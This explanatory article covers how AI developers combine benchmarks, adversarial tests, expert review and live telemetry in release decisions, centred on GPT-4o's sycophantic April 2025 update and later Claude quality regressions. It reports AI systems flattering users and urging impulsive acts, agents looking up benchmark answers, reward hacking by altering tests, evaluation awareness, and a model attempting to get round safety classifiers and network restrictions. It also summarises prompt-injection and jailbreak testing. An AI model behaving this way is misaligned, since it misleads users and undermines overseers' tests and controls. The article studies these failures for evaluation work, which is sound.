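# How AI developers combine benchmarks, adversarial tests, user data and expert review when deciding whether to release a model

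## The four kinds of evidence and how a release is decided

When a company has trained a new AI model, it has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. Most of these models are now large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained model how it will behave with millions of people, so developers collect evidence from offline benchmarks, adversarial tests, expert review and live use. Each source of evidence used in the decision is called a signal.

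Every signal is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the developer cares about. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline tests as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that safety tests are proxies too. Testers measure whether a model supplies information relevant to a biological attack or shortens the planning, because they cannot test it in a real attack.

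The order in which the evidence arrives is easiest to see by following one model. Heron 2 is a fictional successor to Heron 1, a fictional assistant for chat and coding, and its figures are invented. Engineers save snapshots of the model during training, and they keep some variants only for testing, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, describes tests on several snapshots. Its final judgement on catastrophic risks is based on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Anyone who quotes a test result therefore needs to know which snapshot was tested.

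### Offline benchmarks and the harness

An offline benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the developer runs without real users. What it measures is the model plus a good deal of other software. A language model alone only turns text into more text. To have it repair a program, engineers must give it instructions and tools, manage how much of its earlier work stays in view and, in a test, mark the outcome. The software that does all this is the harness. (Many researchers call the part around the agent a scaffold and keep "harness" for the testing machinery.)

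A harness can unintentionally spoil a result. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used language models to help search the logs. They found a data leak in one harness for an airline customer-service test and excluded that harness from their analysis. On another benchmark, the prompt included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 declined to answer some questions even when it had found the right information.

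Those 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for evaluating one agent once, from under a dollar to about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate twenty research papers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median for one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, but developers pay it repeatedly. *EarlyEval* (2026) assumes dozens of passes in a development cycle, at several hundred dollars each even for SWE-bench Verified, a comparatively cheap set of real software issues. Agents' results also vary between runs, so one pass is weak evidence. On τ-bench, which includes the airline customer-service test, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs, according to *AI evals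 are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

Heron 2 solves 71% of its developer's coding tasks, compared with 64% for Heron 1. The evaluation team has these scores before anyone else has used the model, and can still send it back to training. The team's main worry should be that a score overstates the model's ability. In the original version of τ-bench, for example, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

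### Adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, people or programs try to make the model fail. The people, called a red team, may be employees or outsiders. Testers record how often an attack works and what harm it would allow, sometimes on the model alone and sometimes with the product's safeguards in place. The tests mostly require skilled people's time, plus computing power for automated attacks.

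The result of an adversarial test depends a good deal on what the testers count. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file that an agent will read. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and the additional safeguards off, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection every time they try.

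Adversarial tests are the most likely to go out of date. A model can resist every attack in a fixed collection and fail against a new one, which is why Anthropic warns of a "false sense of security". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one precaution in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacker program that had supplied no training data, so a good result on that half cannot be due simply to the model learning to resist an attacker used in its training. A clean result still means only that these attackers found nothing in the number of tries they had.

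Heron 2's safety team finds two attacks that work. Engineers train the model to resist both, which produces a new snapshot. The existing benchmark scores came from the old snapshot, which the company no longer plans to release, so the evaluation team runs the benchmarks again.

Next, employees start to use Heron 2. This is already a kind of release, because an agent with access to company systems can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI made internal use of GPT-6 Astra conditional on new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within what its developer intends and permits, and restricted access at first. A release gate is a condition like this one that a model must meet before its developer releases it or widens access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between sandboxed research and external deployment.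 Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in the same month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and announced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research that model's successors.

### Expert review

In expert review, qualified people judge a model by using it or by reading its outputs and transcripts. They can notice qualities that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI informally calls its version "vibe checks" and assigns them to model designers who know its written principles of model behaviour well. It admits that taste plays a part. Anthropic gathers feedback from pilot users inside and outside the company.

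This method takes the working time of a few people whom the company could use elsewhere. Uplift trials, a related method in which researchers compare how people manage a task with and without the model, require more resources. Anthropic may skip these trials for a model that does not push the frontier of ability, reasoning that they would be unlikely to change the risk assessment.

Human judgement is limited as evidence because the verdict depends on whom the developer asks. CSET lists the tester's expertise, mood and rapport with teammates among the things that nobody can standardise. It cites a RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. Reviewers also tend to write notes where the other teams report percentages, and it isn't obvious how to weigh a reviewer's written concern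 against a percentage.

Twelve people use Heron 2 for two weeks. They like it, apart from some complaints about long answers, and their notes go to the head of the product.

### A/B tests, staged rollout and telemetry

Telemetry is data from live use: ratings, usage patterns, error reports and monitored conversations. It usually starts with an A/B test, in which the developer gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. A staged rollout follows, which begins with a small share of users and widens only if nothing goes wrong. (OpenAI's own list of review steps runs in much the same order.)

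The developer gives Heron 2 to 1% of users. They rate its answers slightly higher than the comparison group rates Heron 1's, and the product analysts, who hold this data, see no rise in errors. The developer then expands access to 10% of users, then 50%, then everyone. At each step it can halt the rollout or return users to Heron 1, but it can't undo conversations that have already happened.

Observations of this kind are easy to collect, but the users carry the risk. No earlier test can produce as many observations, and larger numbers make rare behaviour easier to detect. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 completions, a test of 1,000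 completions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905).

Telemetry records what users liked and did, which may differ from what served them. A user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that is confident but wrong. Some early releases also go to users who don't represent the public. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI first gave the model, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access to follow over the following weeks. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a preview of GPT-5.6 for "trusted partners" only, which the US government had requested so that it could assess the model's capabilities. Choosing trusted users first limits the harm, but the developer learns less about everyone else.

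### Goodhart's law

All four kinds of evidence become less reliable when a developer treats them as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975, and the idea is best known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus some discrepancy, so picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for error. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a candidate that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. The score overstates its quality, but choosing the top scorer is still right. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, selecting more strongly can become useless or, in the worst case, harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously*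 (2025) calls these two outcomes the weak and strong Goodhart regimes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harmful kind. A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They let one large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller ones on its verdicts, and then selected answers by the small models' scores. As selection grew harder, quality in the eyes of the large model rose, peaked and fell. For the method in which the small model picks the best of *n* answers, the gain in quality followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* says how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and its square is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the invented values α = 4 and β = 1, and a score that simply rises as 4*d*, the numbers come out like this:

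| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in score, 4*d* | Gain in quality, *d*(4 − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| about 150 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Between the last two rows, the score rises by half but the quality drops by a quarter, so anyone who watches only the score will see no reason to stop.

The judge in that experiment was a model, so the curve for human judges may look different. Still, the example suggests that how a developer uses a benchmark matters. Choosing the highest-scoring of a few dozen finished candidates optimizes only mildly for the score, and in the table it would still improve quality. Training against the same score for thousands of steps can optimize for it much more strongly.

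### Gaming by the developer and gaming by the model

Goodhart's law can apply without any bad intent. Harness gaming is narrower. It means getting a high score by exploiting the test set-up instead of having the ability the test should measure. Either the developer or the model can do it. A developer might tune a model to one public benchmark, or try many set-ups and publish the most flattering result. A model might find a shortcut during the test, which evaluators call cheating. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and looked up the answer instead of solving the task.

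A model's shortcut shows up in the transcript of the run, if someone reads it, but a developer's shortcut lies in choices about training and reporting that outsiders seldom see. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Claude Opus 5 evaluations in-house. One defence is to keep some test questions private so that developers cannot over-train to them. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that participants in a 2024 workshop discussed this idea.

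Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out, which raises its score without a matching gain in ability. This often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks.

Reward hacking starts in training. A developer rewards a model for a measurable result, and the model learns to earn the reward in an unintended way, such as by altering the tests its code should pass. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes reward hacking as closely related to Goodhart's law and cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to prevent it.

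Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change how the model behaves, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat an answer. It distinguishes this from acting on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

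Deciding whether to release Heron 2 was easy because its signals agreed. The decision would have been harder if three of the twelve reviewers had written that the model claimed to have finished work it had not finished, while the other signals stayed the same. The coding score would still have risen by seven points, the red team would have had nothing new to report, and users in the A/B test would still have preferred the new version. The three reviewers might have had bad luck with their prompts, or they might have seen a problem that the benchmark does not cover and that users had not noticed yet. The developer would still have had to release the model or hold it back, so it would have needed to decide which signal to trust and why.

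## How expert testers were overruled on GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on to impulsive acts. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of the release decision and said it had been wrong.

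### Which tests could stop the update

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions for this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the company kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on users. Employees came to call the winner HH. OpenAI's account gives these review steps:

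| Step | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI describes no such power | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in use, and whether it fits OpenAI's written principles | OpenAI describes no such power | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
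| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Yes | No failure reported |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Rarely: OpenAI used them more to track progress | No result reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe harms such as cyberattacks or bioweapons, and resistance to attack | Yes, but OpenAI ran them only for frontier models or risky new products | No result reported |
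| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | OpenAI describes no such power | Users liked it |

Sycophancy can harm someone who asks an ordinary question in good faith, so tests for malicious use were unlikely to catch it. No other step in the release process measured it either. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made their work part of that process.

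This gap was odd because OpenAI had already written that it did not want a sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, has an entire section on sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Why the A/B test shared the fault in the training

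Late in training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards the answers that score higher. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

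This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a quarter of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.675, but if approval makes up half, the flattering answer does, at 0.75 to 0.65. Training favours the flattering answer once approval makes up more than a third of the reward.

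If both answers went into an A/B test that counted users' thumbs ratings, the flattering one would win by 0.9 to 0.5. The test couldn't expose the fault because it would count the same signal that caused it. OpenAI's real A/B test also looked at preferences and usage, but those favoured HH too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. To a large extent, this probably just confirmed that training for approval had produced approval, though it looked like independent confirmation that the training had worked. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

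Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimize, which would be the effect that Gao and colleagues measured. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Chatbot users who give thumbs ratings are normally judging answers to their own prompts. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solve problems with a sycophantic model, attributes sycophancy in chat models, not only OpenAI's, to training for positive user feedback.

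Users' ratings still contain useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is a less reliable signal, and Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks it.

### What the testers noticed, and what happened next

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and was excessively approving of users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

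Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test notes. The difference matters because OpenAI had evidence and discounted it if the testers had named the fault, but lacked evidence if they had only a vague feeling. Neither account is impartial, since the employees spoke after the failure, when it is easy to remember having been right, and the vaguer account makes the managers who approved the launch look better. The employees also said the expert check came after the A/B test, which would mean the testers were objecting to a candidate that had already won that test.

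OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day, so everybody already had the new model when it began two days of monitoring. During those two days, users complained of absurd flattery. One asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have given OpenAI more chance to stop partway.

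OpenAI rolled back only to a version from late March, which employees called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in maths, science and coding. If they are right, OpenAI gave scores for ability more weight than a known fault in behaviour for the second time within a week.

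The A/B test probably measured users' preferences accurately, despite the complaints. Those came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who aren't a random sample, and the average user may well have still preferred HH. Lambert even raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's mistake was to treat preference as a measure of how well the model served people.

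### The Bing bug

Microsoft had run into a related problem with its search engine, Bing, more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bug looked like a big success by Bing's own top-level goals, which included its share of all search queries and its revenue per search.

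The explanation is simple once someone looks at what the users were doing. People who can't find what they want search again. They also click on more advertisements, because the advertisements look relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues break down the number of distinct queries in a month like this:

users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session is a period of activity that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so a change in the product can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user visits ten times a month and makes two queries each time, or 20 in all. Bad results lead him to skip one visit and make 2.5 queries on each of the others. He now makes 22.5 queries, 12.5% more than before, although he likes the search engine less. Kohavi and colleagues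 therefore recommend increasing sessions per user as the main goal, since satisfied users come back more often. They would keep queries per session low, provided that people still complete their tasks.

Bing's remedy of tracking sessions per user would not have helped OpenAI, because HH also won on a similar measure, the rate at which users returned each day. Bing's bug frustrated users, who would eventually have left, but HH pleased people, and flattery may itself be a reason to return. OpenAI had some evidence that people who use a chatbot more don't necessarily benefit more. It had run a month-long study of 981 people with researchers at MIT, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the finding makes it hard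 to treat a rising return rate as a sign that a model is good for its users.

In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Longer-term measurement would have exposed the Bing bug, but it would expose flattery only if people eventually tire of it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

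OpenAI's most important promise in the May post was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block one on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B experiments and, in some cases, let interested users try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

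OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in responses to free users and 75% less prevalent in responses to paid users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in live experiments, which it had not done when it tested HH. The figures may overstate the improvement if a similar scorer graded the tests, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training.

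OpenAI later tested for related problems. In autumn 2025 it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses on these subjects. OpenAI has also begun to rerun past user conversations with new models before release. The table of contents of *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has no separate entry for sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it without publishing the result.

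There is less evidence for the alpha phase. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, and its announcement of GPT-5.1 mentions "early testing". Neither was clearly an opt-in trial for ordinary users.

The August 2026 update is also a partial test of OpenAI's promise to block launches. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant difference. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

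This resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also set aside a warning because the live data was fine. But this time the online experiments looked for undesirable responses, so they tested the concern directly, whereas HH's A/B test had measured users' approval. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI says their error rates do not represent normal use. Still, harmful answers about self-harm are rare, so a limited experiment can miss an increase. The release is defensible on the published evidence, but it shows that the 2025 promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

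Users' approval has kept much of its influence, partly for good reasons. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained of losing the rapport they had built with the old model. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI later made GPT-5.1 Instant "warmer by default", saying users had clearly told it they wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to. GPT-5 had done better on the new sycophancy tests, but those tests could not show what some people would miss about GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a less comfortable motive for pleasing users, the goal set in an October 2025 memo of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

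### How much the testers' unease should have counted

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says that models that feel weird are common. He adds that researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, so trusting a gut feeling over the numbers "feels risky". He also rejects the view, which he hears from respected people in the field, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. Yet he cites Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data usually measures the wrong thing.

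There are decent reasons to distrust expert instinct. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas that teams tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. This evidence is indirect, because predicting that your own idea will succeed is a different skill from noticing a fault in somebody else's model. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about how risky an update is. She expects these judgements to shift as people learn what the models can do.

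Hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than they are. People remember HH because the testers' unease turned out to be justified. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of earlier updates that felt off but proved harmless, so outsiders can't tell how often such warnings are right.

Even a warning that is usually false can deserve attention, though. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 updates are sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of their 26 warnings, or 31%, are correct. Since flattery pleases users, suppose also that 6 of the 8 sycophantic updates that worried testers win their A/B tests, compared with 9 of the 18 sound ones. Of the 15 updates that worried testers and won their A/B tests, 6 are sycophantic, so a good A/B result raises the chance that a warning is correct from 31% to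 40%.

OpenAI instead took the users' approval as grounds to discount the testers. It could have seen the problem in April by asking what the testers disliked and checking the favourable measurements, none of which covered it. Cancelling a launch whenever testers felt uneasy would stop many sound updates, and a 40% chance of a fault might not justify it. But that chance would easily justify a short delay to write a test.

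That test might have failed too. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but also asks what they would have shown. The GPT-5 card doesn't settle this because it gives no separate score for HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

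## Faults in Claude that users noticed and evaluations missed

Users' ratings of GPT-4o misled OpenAI, but Claude's users were right when they complained, twice within a year, that the model had become worse. Anthropic's evaluations had given little or no warning. The causes were bugs and product decisions, and neither Anthropic nor the model was gaming a test. Developers keep changing the software around a model after launch, and each change is a small release that can break something.

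### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's apps and API (the interface that other companies' programs use) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three overlapping bugs.

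The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. These servers were configured for inputs of up to a million tokens, which Anthropic was preparing to allow (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). From 5 August, the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic over servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

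The fault affected many more people than those shares suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33). The actual misrouting was less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One user could get a whole conversation of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's platform, the share of requests misrouted peaked at only 0.18%.

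The second bug was a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It sometimes made the models likely to produce tokens that should have been very unlikely. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

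The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code for the TPU. To write each token, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes dropped out, because some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, and the two could rank different tokens first. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler bug. That bug affected "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, which in some configurations returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning debugging tools on or off could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic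 confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4.

Before making changes like these, Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers do spot checks, and deploys to a small group first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a broken line of code may see the error message, fix the line and still pass the test. Privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers people were complaining about.

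### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is mainly about the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its context. The company had not changed the models, and the API worked normally.

The first of the three changes was to Claude Code's "effort" setting, which controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before it reports back (Hallie, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, 2026). On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users waited so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the loss and accepted it, although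 InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three issues. It misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which a coding benchmark doesn't measure. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

The second change, which Anthropic introduced on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. It repeated itself, forgot things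 and used odd tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

This change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by employees. Many employees were using a build meant for testing new features rather than the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried external builds.

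Some customers routinely leave sessions idle for an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger this bug.

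The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic added it when releasing Opus 4.7 on 16 April because the model tends to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

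One bad result among many evaluations could be chance. If a change has no effect and engineers run 20 independent evaluations, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% significance threshold. But a drop in both models is less likely to be chance. Removing two sentences from a prompt also takes little effort, so Anthropic didn't need strong proof before doing it.

### How an average hides a local fault

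A fault lowers an average score by the share of requests it affects multiplied by the average drop in score on those requests. Suppose that Claude normally passes 70% of 1,000 single-request test tasks, and that a fault sends 0.8% of requests, or 8 tasks, to the wrong server. Even if all 8 fail, Claude loses only the 5 or 6 passes it would otherwise have had among them, and its score falls to about 69.4%. If Claude recovers often enough to halve that loss, its score falls to about 69.7%.

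Chance alone typically moves the score by more than 0.6 points, so nobody could detect a fall of that size in one such run. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies because of luck in the tasks and answers, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. To detect the fall reliably with the usual significance test, the team would need more than 50,000 tasks for each version.

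At 16%, the same calculation gives a fall of up to 11 points, which is easy to see. But the evaluation would have to go through the same routing as customers' requests, during the hours when the fault was at its worst. A test on a correctly configured server would show no fall even then, because it contains no misrouted requests.

The 8 failures would be obvious if someone sorted the results by server. When Claude works properly, the chance that it fails 8 tasks out of 8 is 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000. The same 1,000 results would therefore be strong evidence of a fault in one group of servers, even though their average doesn't reveal it. But it is hard to know how to sort the results. The useful groups for the 2025 bugs were server, chip and model, but for the reasoning bug an analyst would have had to separate old sessions from new ones.

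### How many tasks a three-point drop requires

The length limit was hard to detect for a different reason. It applied to everybody but did only modest damage, and detecting a drop of three points takes more tasks than many benchmarks contain. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, described the remedy for noisy evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), ten months before the company's first postmortem named them as a problem.

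Suppose that the old version passes 70% of tasks and engineers test each version on its own set of *n* tasks. A pass-or-fail score with a 70% pass rate has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.42 / *n*). A difference reaches the usual 95% significance level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For three points this gives

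*n* = 1.96² × 0.42 / 0.03² ≈ 1,800 tasks per version.

Even 1,800 questions is a low estimate. If the real drop is exactly three points, the measured drop will be below three about half the time, and the team will miss it. To catch it in 80% of trials, the team has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of questions to about 3,700. HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, has 164 questions, so a difference would have to be about ten points to count as significant.

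Pairing makes this cheaper. Engineers give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are hard for both, and these tell the team nothing about which version is better. In an unpaired test they add noise, because one version may happen to get more of the easy ones, but in a paired test they cancel out. Suppose that only the old version passes on 12% of tasks and only the new one on 9%. The difference is still three points, but the variance falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and the number of tasks falls by half. The closer the two versions are in behaviour, the larger the saving:

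| Comparison | Tasks for a 3-point difference to reach 95% significance | Tasks to catch a real 3-point drop 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | about 1,800 per version | about 3,700 per version |
| Paired, versions disagree on 21% of tasks | about 890 | about 1,800 |
| Paired, versions disagree on 11% of tasks | about 470 | about 950 |

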